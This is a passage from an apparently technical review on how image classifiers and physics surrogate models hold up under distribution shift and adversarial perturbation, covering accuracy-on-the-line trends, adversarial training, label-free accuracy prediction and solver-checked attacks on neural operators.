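By 2019 researchers had tuned classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years, so the published scores might partly have reflected that tuning. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets, following the original methods as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10 they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original dataset came from, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet they collected Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals and showed them to paid online workers in grids of 48. The workers selected the images that contained a named object, and 10,000 of these made up the new test set.

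Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues list eight ImageNet models, ranging from 1st to 65th place, and none moved by more than three places.

Each point gained on the original test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. This is evidence against tuning as the cause of the drops, because later models had gone through more tuning and so should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning lowered every model's score on the new images by the same amount, but they think the new images are a little harder.

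Three ImageNet test sets drawn from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels, differed only in how often workers had selected the images. When the selection rates matched those of the original images, average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original score. With images that at least 70% of workers had selected, it was 3.2 points below, and with the most frequently selected images it was 2.1 points above. This data-cleaning choice therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the full spread among convolutional networks developed over the previous several years. Absolute accuracy can change substantially even under a very mild shift in the data, though the ranking of the models is much more stable.

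### Fitting the line and reading it

Original and new accuracy lie close to a straight line in these experiments. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such lines under many other shifts. They trained models of different kinds on the same data, tested each on an original and a shifted test set, and plotted each model as a point with its two accuracies as coordinates. Before fitting a line, they converted each accuracy to a probit, the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The conversion helps because the 100% limit on accuracy bends any long trend, and probits have no upper limit.

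The table applies this conversion to five of the CIFAR-10 models tested by Recht and colleagues.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| Early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| Random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

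In percentage points the best model loses much less than the worst, but in probits they all lose about the same. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce this pattern. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and that the chance of a correct label is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

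accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Raising the average difficulty μ lowers every classifier's probit by the same amount. An accurate classifier then loses fewer percentage points because it starts closer to 100% accuracy, not because it resists the shift better. Its error can still grow by a larger factor. PyramidNet's error rises from 1.6% to 4.5%, a factor of 2.8, while the random-features model's rises from 14.4% to 26.9%, a factor of 1.9. The most accurate model has the lowest error under shift but also the largest degradation factor, the measure Shikhman uses for equation solvers.

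The line also provides a baseline for claims that a training method improves robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy the line gives for a model with the same original score

On ImageNet, the line fitted by Recht and colleagues, in plain percentages, predicts accuracy on the new images as 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2. The network ResNet-152 scores 78.3% on the original images, so the line predicts 66.7% on the new ones. It actually scores 67.0%, which is 0.3 points above the line, and this difference is its effective robustness. A network with the same original score and 72% on the new images would have an effective robustness of 5.3 points. Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, which is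 the change in a given model's accuracy on the shifted data when a method is applied to it. They want both measures to be positive, because a method can raise a model above the line while lowering its accuracy on both the original and the shifted data.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including photographs of objects in unusual settings and frames from videos. For models without any robustness method, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on the shifted sets well. A line fitted to the two accuracies explained nearly all the variation on the rebuilt ImageNet set (R² = 1.00) and less on one of the video sets (R² = 0.83). Most methods designed to improve robustness did not raise accuracy on natural shifts above what the line predicted, even when they helped against artificial blur or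 noise.

Training on much larger and more varied data was the main exception, but the gains were small. Three of the best models had effective robustness of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points, compared with a typical accuracy drop of more than 10 points, and a fourth, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below the line. Models trained to resist adversarial perturbations were, on average, 6.7 points above the line when Taori and colleagues scored them on the worst of several neighbouring frames in one video set. However, their relative robustness was −8.5 points because the training had lowered their accuracy on the standard test so much.

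In experiments with more than 3,000 trained models, Miller and colleagues found similar lines for other kinds of test data as well as rebuilt test sets. Across 1,060 models, R² was 0.997 between accuracy on CIFAR-10 and accuracy on a second reproduction of it. For satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world, R² was 0.984. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training image, followed the same trend as neural networks. Longer training or more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

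Miller and colleagues' theory covers linear classifiers on normally distributed data with d dimensions. If the direction of the shift is random and independent of the models, the probit-transformed accuracies lie near a line, and the deviations shrink in proportion to 1/√d. If an adversary who knows the models picks the direction, the relationship can be far from linear. This suggests that a trend found on natural shifts should not be expected to hold on adversarial ones.

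### Where the line breaks

The correlation can be weak even without an adversary. In the Camelyon17 dataset, models classify patches of tissue by whether they contain cancer, and the shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one.

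Random noise on CIFAR-10 images also weakened the trend. R² was only 0.44 with independent noise on each pixel, but 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images and so varied most in the directions in which real images vary most. Independent noise also changes images in directions where the training data hardly vary. A model's response in those directions has little effect on its test score, as with x2 in the theory above, so equally accurate models can respond very differently to this noise.

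Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that the correlation can be negative. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each from ten random starts, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They also trained 24 copies of the last layer at once, penalising them for relying on the same features. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals and on the new one rose together up to a point, after which further gains on the familiar hospitals came with losses on the new one. Inverse patterns also appeared, to different extents, in four of five other datasets.

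This can happen when a feature is helpful in the original data and misleading in the shifted data. Suppose that cows stand on grass in the training photographs and on sand in the shifted ones, while camels do the reverse. A classifier that relies more on the background will do better on the first set and worse on the second, so the model with the best original score will be the wrong choice for the shifted data.

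An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues had found no such trade-offs. Teney and colleagues reproduced that result from their own data by keeping only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotting all ten networks together. The inverse trend disappeared, and the models formed a vertical band with similar original accuracy and widely varying shifted accuracy. A correlation across models therefore depends partly on which models researchers choose to compare.

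Errors in the training labels are another cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. They coloured the digits to partly match the labels and made some of the labels wrong. The colours were less informative in the shifted test. With few wrong labels, original and shifted accuracy rose together, but with many they moved in opposite directions. The researchers also trained more than 400 models on satellite images with labels they had tied to geographic regions. Some models were trained on clean labels and others on labels corrupted with probability 0.5.

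On the satellite images, the reversal appeared only among models that fitted every corrupted label. When training on the corrupted labels stopped earlier, the correlation stayed positive, though weaker than with clean labels. A network can fit a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the object, so a shift in those details disturbs its predictions. In simulations with a linear classifier, more training data raised accuracy on the original data and lowered it on the shifted data, because a larger dataset with the same error rate has more wrong labels to memorise.

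### Attacking a classifier with its own gradient

An attack is aimed at a particular model, unlike the shifts described so far (except in one test set that Taori and colleagues included, which collects images that one network gets wrong). A simple classifier shows how much difference aiming makes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the products and chooses a label by the sign of the total. Attacks are usually allowed to change each number by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. If every number changes by that amount with a random sign, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by 0.017. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the changes add up, and the total moves by 0.96. The aimed change moves the total 55 times as far, although each number changes by the same amount.

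In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. The standard attack, called projected gradient descent, works as follows.

1. Start with a test image and its correct label, and add a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Training uses a similar calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed.
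4. Move every pixel value a small step up or down, whichever increases the loss.
5. Bring back any value that has moved further than the budget allows or left the valid range.
6. Repeat from step 2, often 20 times or more, and then try again from other random starts. The model fails on the image if any of the attempts produces a wrong label.

*Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* describes a faster version of the attack, which takes a single step as large as the budget, and notes that it succeeds relatively rarely. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) starts the repeated attack from 100,000 random points around each image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. A reported figure is an upper limit on the true one, because a stronger attack might make the model mislabel more images.

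Ordinary classifiers have almost no robust accuracy. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a normally trained model got none of 10,000 test images right under a 20-step attack with three restarts. The classifiers in *CÆNL* (2026), a study of how to select training data, got zero or one right out of 5,000, even where the new selection methods had improved their ordinary accuracy. These results refute the guarantee for small worst-case changes. They also leave no correlation to measure among ordinary classifiers, because nearly all have zero robust accuracy regardless of their ordinary accuracy.

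### Adversarial training and its price

The main defence is adversarial training, which runs an attack during training and teaches the model to label the attacked images correctly. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) writes the objective as a weighted sum:

α × loss on the original image + (1 − α) × loss on the attacked image

The attacked image keeps the original label, so the method needs no new labels, although each attack takes extra computation.

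The resulting model's robustness depends strongly on the budget. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a fairly small network trained on a mixture of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images is 92.1% accurate without an attack, 86.4% with a budget of 1/255, 66.7% with 4/255 and 43.5% with 8/255.

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks such models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that its most robust CIFAR-10 model has an accuracy of 93.6% without an attack (clean accuracy) and 75.28% under attack (robust accuracy) at a budget of 8/255. For ImageNet, the clean accuracy is 78.80% and the robust accuracy is 62.12% at a budget of 4/255. These robust accuracies are a large improvement on zero, but the best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies about a quarter of images after changes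 that are hard to see.

Bunzel also compared the 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy is 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points lower on ImageNet and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but in a hundred classes. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a score for an ordinary model of the exact design. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points, while those on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet change little. Two robust models are slightly more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, so the loss is not the same for every method. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable for some data, but these comparisons don't show whether it is unavoidable for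 photographs.

Among models that have all had adversarial training, accuracy and robustness can rise together. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four leading ImageNet models with clean accuracies of 71.0, 74.7, 78.8 and 79.7% and robust accuracies of 42.2, 49.7, 60.1 and 62.3%, respectively. The two most accurate models are also much larger than the other two, so size may explain both improvements. Including models without adversarial training would break the pattern, since they would combine high clean accuracy with almost no robustness. The sign of the correlation between clean and robust accuracy thus depends on whether the models compared share a training method.

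### Whether robustness carries over to new conditions

A robust score is also a benchmark result, measured on familiar images with a familiar attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested whether the score predicts robustness to other images and attacks. They evaluated 706 models on 23 kinds of shifted images, including rebuilt test sets, fog and blur, and against six attacks that most of the models had not been trained on. Some of these attacks had a larger budget or one measured differently, while others changed the colours or slightly warped the image. The table gives five of their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent.

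| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy on shifted images | Robust accuracy against unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
| HE | 85.1 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 52.6 | 31.6 | 26.5 |
| FBF | 83.3 | 43.3 | 25.3 | 24.8 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The first four methods are forms of adversarial training. Their robustness fell sharply on shifted images, but their ranking stayed the same. For most of the shifts, a straight line explained more than 90% of the variation between models. The exceptions included fog and noise. Under Gaussian noise, one method lost 46 points of robustness, compared with an average of 9.

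Li and colleagues point out that the most robust models lose the most under shift, and describe this as diminishing returns. Averaged over shifted images and unseen attacks, BDM's robust accuracy falls by about 31 percentage points and FBF's by 18, but both keep about 57% of their starting value. In this comparison, improvements in robustness on the original data partly carry over.

Robustness against one attack does not always carry over to unseen attacks. Robustness under one limit on pixel changes predicted robustness under a larger limit well, with R² above 0.7 in every setting, but on CIFAR-10 it had almost no relation to robustness against warped images. HE and TRADES, for example, are nearly equal on the attack they were trained against but 20 points apart on the unseen ones.

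CARD-Deck led RobustBench's separate ranking for corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones. It has the highest clean accuracy in the table and classifies 83.5% of the shifted images correctly when not attacked, but it misclassifies almost every image under attack. Robustness to natural shifts and robustness to worst-case changes are separate properties that need separate tests. Clean accuracy on the original images had no clear relation to robust accuracy on shifted images for CIFAR-10, and only a weak one for ImageNet.

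Li and colleagues estimate that current methods would reach at most 66% robust accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. They calculated these limits by extending the fitted lines to a model with perfect robustness on the original data, which assumes that the trends continue far beyond the existing models. HE is already 16 points more robust to unseen attacks than predicted, so a new method might also depart from the trend.

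Reznik and colleagues searched for failures on images that were not restricted by a pixel budget. They used a generator, a network that produces images from a list of numbers, and adjusted the numbers until two robust models confidently gave the same image different labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four models matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

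The average of about 50% follows from the design, because whenever two models disagree and a person must choose between their answers, exactly one model matches. None of the four models did clearly better than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had no part in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These models resisted small pixel changes but still did not share people's category boundaries, and a search through realistic variations could find the difference.

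### Predicting shifted accuracy without labels

All of these tests need correct labels for the shifted images, which a user in a new setting may not have. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids the need for these labels by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer on the original and the shifted images. Where accuracies follow a line, these agreement rates tend to follow one with a similar slope, so a user can fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted images. Li and colleagues found that agreement under attack also follows a line, with an R² of 0.99 on one rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set.

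In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this method with nine others, many of them based on how confident a model is in its answers. They measured how well each method ranked 1,444 trained models by their true accuracy on 29 shifted datasets. The score was a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 means a reversed one. Nine of the ten methods scored above 0.7 on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but none did on either of two datasets of photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations.

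Agreement between models was among the best methods and scored above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets. On Camelyon17, where accuracies do not follow a line, it scored −0.64, so it tended to rank worse models higher. The methods also did badly on small groups that break a pattern in the training data. In one set of portraits, for example, most of the blond people in the training data are women, and models confidently label blond men as not blond. As of 2025, label-free prediction worked best where the shift was artificial or the usual trend held, but users without labels cannot easily check whether the trend holds.

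### What carries over to physics models

The same test for a correlation can be applied directly to physics surrogates. It requires many surrogates with a wide range of in-distribution errors, all run on the same shifted cases, and a fitted trend that separates better robustness from better accuracy. Since relative L2 errors can exceed 100%, the logarithm of the error is a more natural scale than the probit. The ImageNet models of Recht and colleagues had accuracies from 21 to 83%, and a trend over such a wide range is little help in predicting which of several nearly equal models, such as the four heat-exchanger surrogates, will do best.

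Some causes of a broken trend are less likely in physics. A deterministic solver does not mislabel its outputs at random, so surrogates trained on simulations should largely avoid the problem Sanyal and colleagues found with memorised errors. Measured data, however, do contain errors. Either kind of data can contain misleading features, and the heat exchanger's sine-shaped wall heating could introduce one.

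An attack's advantage over random noise also depends on the number of inputs. In the linear example, the advantage equals the square root of that number, so it is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image but only about 10 for the heat exchanger, which has 102 inputs.

A gradient attack on a classifier holds the correct label fixed, so the same attack on a surrogate would increase Sun's L2. To increase the solver-referenced error L3, the attack must also account for how the solver's answer changes with the input, using either the solver's derivatives or repeated solver runs. Adversarial training has the same difficulty because each attacked flow needs a new solution, whereas an attacked image can keep its label. Researchers have nonetheless begun to train neural operators this way.

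Zero robust accuracy in image classifiers also does not imply that small perturbations produce large errors in surrogates. A classifier is wrong as soon as an image crosses a category boundary, even by a tiny amount, while the error of a predicted flow usually grows gradually. An engineer can define a similar failure rate for a surrogate only by choosing a tolerance, such as 5% error over the whole field or at the hottest point, and the rate can change with that choice.

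Comparing models without a reference answer is more informative for fields than for labels in one respect, which is that the size of a disagreement sets a minimum error. If two surrogates' predictions for the same input differ by an amount D, at least one must be wrong by D/2 or more, because the distance between the predictions cannot exceed the sum of their distances from the true answer. A large disagreement therefore reveals an error without a solver run, but a small one does not show that either prediction is accurate, since two surrogates trained on the same sine curves can make the same mistake.

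## Attacks on trained equation-solving models

Researchers have attacked trained surrogates for a heat exchanger, seepage through porous material and several fluid equations. After limited changes to their inputs, surrogates with low test errors gave predictions that were much less accurate or very different. The largest published increases in error come from a study that did not rerun the solver on the changed inputs, so some of the reported error may be the correct response to those changes. Studies that did rerun the solver found smaller increases.

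### Four surrogates for one heat exchanger

Roy and colleagues attacked the four heat-exchanger surrogates described earlier. MIMONet encodes the inlet conditions, the wall heating and the position separately and feeds all three encodings into one network. NOMAD multiplies the encoded inputs by the encoded position and decodes the result. S-DeepONet processes the 100 wall-heating values one at a time and updates a memory at each step. POD-DeepONet predicts how strongly to mix 32 fixed patterns extracted from the training data for each output field.

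For each of the 310 test cases, a differential evolution search chose up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the 102 inputs and new values for them within the one-standard-deviation limit. This method keeps a population of candidate changes, combines them into new ones and retains those that work better. It needs only black-box access to the model. An attack succeeded at the 30% threshold if it changed the prediction by more than 30% of its original size, measured as a relative L2 difference. For comparison, the researchers tried 50 random changes per case within the same limits.

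| Surrogate | Test error | Success, 1 input | Success, 3 inputs | Success, 10 inputs | Random success, 3 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 1.34% | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% | 0.3% |
| NOMAD | 1.28% | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% | 0.0% |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.52% | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 1.9% |
| S-DeepONet | 1.45% | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 1.0% |

When attacks change three inputs, their success rates range from 13.1% to 94.5% across the surrogates, although the test errors differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point. These rates are lower limits, because a better search could find more successful attacks. In a separate comparison with ten changed inputs, a gradient-based search succeeded on NOMAD 82% of the time, compared with 66% for differential evolution. But with three changed inputs, the gradient-based search reached only 30% on NOMAD and 10% on MIMONet, so a weak search is unlikely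 to explain the gap between these surrogates and S-DeepONet.

### Concentration and size of sensitivity

Roy and colleagues explain the differences by each surrogate's sensitivities to the 102 inputs, s₁ to s₁₀₂. From these they compute an effective number of inputs:

effective number = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₂)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₀₂²)

The effective number is 1 for a surrogate that responds to only one input, and 10 for one that responds equally to ten inputs and ignores the rest. The measured values are 1.0 for POD-DeepONet, 4.4 for S-DeepONet and about 32 for both MIMONet and NOMAD. When the number is low, an attacker who can change only a few inputs can still exploit most of the surrogate's sensitivity.

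The damage also depends on how large the sensitivities are. If the response is linear and different inputs change the output in unrelated directions, then altering k inputs by up to b each can change the prediction, relative to its size |F|, by at most

b × √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₀₂²) / |F| × share(k)

The square root measures the size of the sensitivity. The factor share(k) measures how concentrated the sensitivity is, and equals the square root of the fraction of the summed squares that comes from the k largest sensitivities. For one input, the share is at least 1 divided by the square root of the effective number, so it is at least 0.99 for POD-DeepONet and at least 0.18 for MIMONet.

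By this account, POD-DeepONet's sensitivity is concentrated but weak, MIMONet's and NOMAD's is strong but spread out, and S-DeepONet's is strong and concentrated enough to make it the easiest to attack. Roy and colleagues add that POD-DeepONet can only combine fixed patterns, which limits how far its output can move. The attack success rate against POD-DeepONet barely rises when the attack changes ten inputs instead of one, because the additional inputs have almost no effect on the model.

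The evidence that POD-DeepONet is weakly sensitive is weaker than it looks. The researchers measure size by the average of the 102 sensitivities, which is 0.0003 for POD-DeepONet and 0.0023 for MIMONet. A surrogate that responds to only one input gets a low average because the other 101 sensitivities are close to zero. The formula uses the square root of the summed squares, which equals 102 times the average divided by the square root of the effective number. This is roughly 0.030 for POD-DeepONet, 0.039 for S-DeepONet, 0.040 for NOMAD and 0.042 for MIMONet. These values differ by a factor of only about 1.4, so most of the apparent difference in size comes from how concentrated each model's sensitivities are.

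With the corrected sizes, the formula fits the single-input results fairly well, since POD-DeepONet has the highest success rate there. It fits less well at three inputs, where it limits S-DeepONet's response to about 1.3 times POD-DeepONet's. The remaining gap could come from inputs whose effects reinforce each other or from a nonlinear response, which the formula leaves out. Four surrogates are too few to test a two-factor explanation.

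### How much of the change is error

The study's headline result is a rise in relative error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the surrogate. Those are the largest values found for each surrogate, while successful attacks average 24% to 42%. Both ranges measure L1, the change in the surrogate's own prediction, which includes any correct response to the changed inputs.

A rough estimate shows how large a correct response could be. The test cases have inlet speeds between 4.0 and 5.0 metres per second, and an attack can reset the speed to any value between 4.25 and 4.77. If pressure relative to the outlet grows with the square of the speed, going from 4.0 to 4.77 raises the true pressure by 42% ((4.77/4.0)² = 1.42). In smooth laminar flow through a plain channel, pressure would grow only in proportion to speed, by 19%. The channel in this study contains obstacles, so the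 true figure may lie in between.

The square rule also gives an estimate of how often an attack would "succeed" against a perfect surrogate. If the whole output followed the rule and the attacker changed only the inlet speed, a case would pass the 30% threshold when its original speed was below 4.18 metres per second, as it is in 18% of cases. The table compares such estimates with the reported results for one changed input.

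| Threshold | Estimated success against a perfect surrogate | Reported success against the four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 20% | 60% | 52–71% |
| 30% | 18% | 9–25% |
| 40% | 3% | 0% |

The match is close, though it may be partly coincidence, since velocities should scale with the inlet speed, not its square. In the successful single-input attacks at the 30% threshold, two of the three velocity components change by 13 to 17% on average in every surrogate. The true velocities would rise by a similar 14 to 19% if the inlet speed were raised to 4.77 in the cases that pass this threshold under the square rule. The pressure and the third velocity component change by more than these simple rules predict. Still, the single-input success rates could look much the same if none of the four surrogates had made a serious error.

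The failure of random changes does not rule this out. If only inlet speed mattered, a random change to one of 102 inputs would alter inlet speed about once in a hundred tries, so random attacks would nearly always fail against a perfect surrogate too.

The attacked errors may also be on a different scale from the 1.5% test error, which would make the reported 25- to 42-fold increase meaningless. Pressures in the training data lie between 98,450 and 102,380 pascals, so two absolute pressure fields in this range can differ by only about 4%. The study reports average pressure changes above 50%, which require subtracting a baseline or rescaling the values. Training used outputs rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and the mean squared error on validation data was 0.012 to 0.014. If that figure refers to the rescaled outputs, the typical error is about √0.012, or 0.11, which is at least 11% of the size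 of a rescaled field. Roy and colleagues computed the test errors of 1.3 to 1.5% in the original units.

### Where a surrogate must be wrong

These objections don't explain the differences between the surrogates. If all four matched the solver, a search would find changes of similar size in each. The changes are roughly similar when attacks alter one input. When they alter three, successful attacks change S-DeepONet's two velocity components by 37 to 38%, but those of the other three surrogates by only 15 to 21%.

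Roy and colleagues also tested each surrogate on altered inputs that had worked as attacks on another. Single-input attacks built for S-DeepONet changed its prediction by more than 30% in 83% of trials, but changed the other surrogates' predictions that much in only 2 to 6% of trials. Either S-DeepONet is too sensitive to these changes or the others are not sensitive enough.

Other results in the same study suggest that S-DeepONet is the wrong one. POD-DeepONet barely responds to any wall-heating value, yet its test error is only 1.5%, even though peak heating in the data varies by a factor of 2.5 independently of the inlet conditions. Heating can therefore have little effect on the true pressure and velocity. About half of the successful three-input attacks on S-DeepONet left the inlet conditions unchanged, yet these attacks changed its prediction by 43% on average.

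Altering three of the 100 heating values changes the total heating by at most about 6% in a typical run, much less than the variation that POD-DeepONet ignores with little loss of accuracy. Most of the 43% is therefore probably error, unless an isolated spike in heating affects the flow differently from a stronger smooth curve.

Running the solver on the attacked inputs would show how many of the successful attacks caused real errors, and whether the surrogates whose predictions changed little were still accurate. A small sample of 30 cases would be enough for a first answer and would take between 22 and 45 hours on the processor used for the original data.

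### Attacks scored against the solver

Adesoji and Chen (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators*, appear to have run the first adversarial test of neural operators. According to Sun, they used solver outputs as the reference and found that the error can grow considerably as the perturbation budget increases. For two of their three equations, they reduced the number of solver runs by storing solved cases and using the solution for the stored input closest to the perturbed one.

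Sun tested how well such shortcuts find real errors. The main example is the Burgers equation, a one-dimensional model of a fluid in which faster parts catch up with slower ones while viscosity smooths the flow. The surrogate is a Fourier neural operator that predicts the final velocity at 1,024 points from the initial velocity. To attack it, Sun perturbed 50 test inputs using several search objectives, then ran the solver on every perturbed input to get the true error. The table gives the squared error, summed over all points and averaged over the 50 inputs, for a budget of 1.0.

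| What the search maximises | True squared error after the attack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.105 |
| Change in the prediction (L1) | 0.099 |
| Gap to the old correct answer (L2) | 0.091 |
| Gap to the nearest of 20,000 stored answers | 0.185 |
| Gap to the new correct answer, ignoring how that answer changes | 0.087 |
| Gap to the new correct answer (L3), using the solver's derivative | 0.726 |

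The attack on L1 left the average true error at 0.099, slightly below the error without any attack, while the attack on L3 raised it to 0.726. L1 therefore works poorly both for scoring attacks and for finding harmful inputs. Someone who tested this surrogate only with attacks on L1, and then ran the solver on the results, would have concluded that it was robust.

This is because an attack on L1 looks for the input changes that move the surrogate's prediction most, and those changes move the solver's answer in nearly the same way. Large errors come from changes that affect the surrogate and the solver differently, which in these experiments tended to be finer ripples in the initial velocity. A search that recomputed the correct answer at every step but ignored its derivative did not find these changes.

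Despite these results, some attacks on L1 may still be harmful. In a local comparison at one Burgers input, Sun found that the Fourier neural operator's strongest responses closely matched the solver's, while a DeepONet's matched much less well. An attack that changes a DeepONet's prediction is therefore more likely to expose a real error. This is consistent with the evidence on S-DeepONet, a model from the same family.

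The squared error rises nearly sevenfold, from 0.105 to 0.726, which means the typical error at a point grows about 2.6-fold, from 0.010 to 0.027. The flow's initial velocities range from 0 to 1. The loss of accuracy is real, but far smaller than the collapse suggested by the heat-exchanger figures.

Sun's other two equations show the same ordering with different gaps. Darcy flow describes seepage through a material. Here, the material's permeability takes one of two values at each point of an 85 × 85 grid. Switching up to 437 of these values, about 6% of the grid, multiplied the error by 3.4 when the search used L3 and by 1.2 when it used L1. In two-dimensional Navier–Stokes flow, the attack on L1 found about half as much error as the attack on L3 at the smallest budget and 59% as much at the largest. At the largest budget, a version of the L3 attack that ignored some of the solver's derivatives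 found slightly more error than the full version, so the L3 results are lower limits on the worst error.

Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, also compared attacked predictions with the solver's answers to the same perturbed inputs. They trained a DeepONet on 600 solver runs of the Burgers equation, each starting from a smooth wave. The attack added one bump to the initial velocity and searched for the most harmful position and height. The average error rose from 3.27% on clean inputs to 12.15% under attack, a factor of 3.7. (Their summary of the heat-exchanger study, with clean errors below 10⁻⁵ and success rates above 98%, does not match the figures in that study.)

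The bumps were large, each covering about 20 of the 64 grid points, and the tallest reached 30 to 60% of the typical peak of the initial wave. The training data contained no such bumps, so the attack combined a distribution shift with a search for the worst bump. A second surrogate, trained partly on waves with random bumps, helps to separate the two effects. Its error was 3.97% on clean inputs and 4.53% under attack, so the search added little when the training data included bumps. Most of the increase to 12.15% therefore seems to come from the distribution shift, and a random bump might have caused much of it.

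In *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) found similar vulnerabilities in models for climate, quantum chemistry, fluid dynamics, the strong nuclear force and wireless communication. Small structured perturbations destabilised predictions in all five areas, even for models that are accurate under normal conditions. The patterns of failure differed between areas, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that each area needs its own robustness tests. For example, the tests must establish the correct response to a perturbation separately for each area, because a small change can have a negligible effect in one system and a large effect in another.

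### Retraining with correct and incorrect answers

Researchers who train a surrogate on perturbed inputs can run the solver again for each input, or skip that run and reuse the original answer. Sun compared both methods on the Burgers equation with randomly perturbed inputs. A later attack raised the original surrogate's loss by 0.0092. The increase was 0.0080 after training with new solver answers, but 0.0428 after training with reused answers, nearly five times the original surrogate's increase.

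Training a model to ignore changes that matter can cause this kind of harm. But on Darcy flow, reusing the old answers did no such harm, and the increase in loss under attack fell to less than half its original value. Random switches in permeability that largely cancel out would change the true flow very little, which may be why the old answers were good enough.

*StablePDENet* avoids solver runs during adversarial training in another way, by penalising predictions that violate the governing equation. Sun objects that a prediction can have a small violation and still be wrong. Sun also objects that, for flows that change over time, the check needs time derivatives, which a surrogate that predicts only the final state does not supply. In Sun's tests on Darcy flow, searches for inputs whose predictions violate the equation found almost no additional error, whether they could switch 100 values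 or 875. Training on such inputs was more useful, reducing the worst squared error under eight attacks from 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. Sun used only the equation penalty from *StablePDENet*, so these results do not test its full method.

### Whether both errors fall together

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* compares five ways of allocating 600 solver runs on the Burgers equation. All five use the solver's answer for every perturbed training input.

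| Training data | Surrogate | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth waves only | Standard | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| 60% with random bumps | Standard | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Smooth waves only | With denoiser | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Chosen by attacks | Standard | 1.69% | 1.74% |
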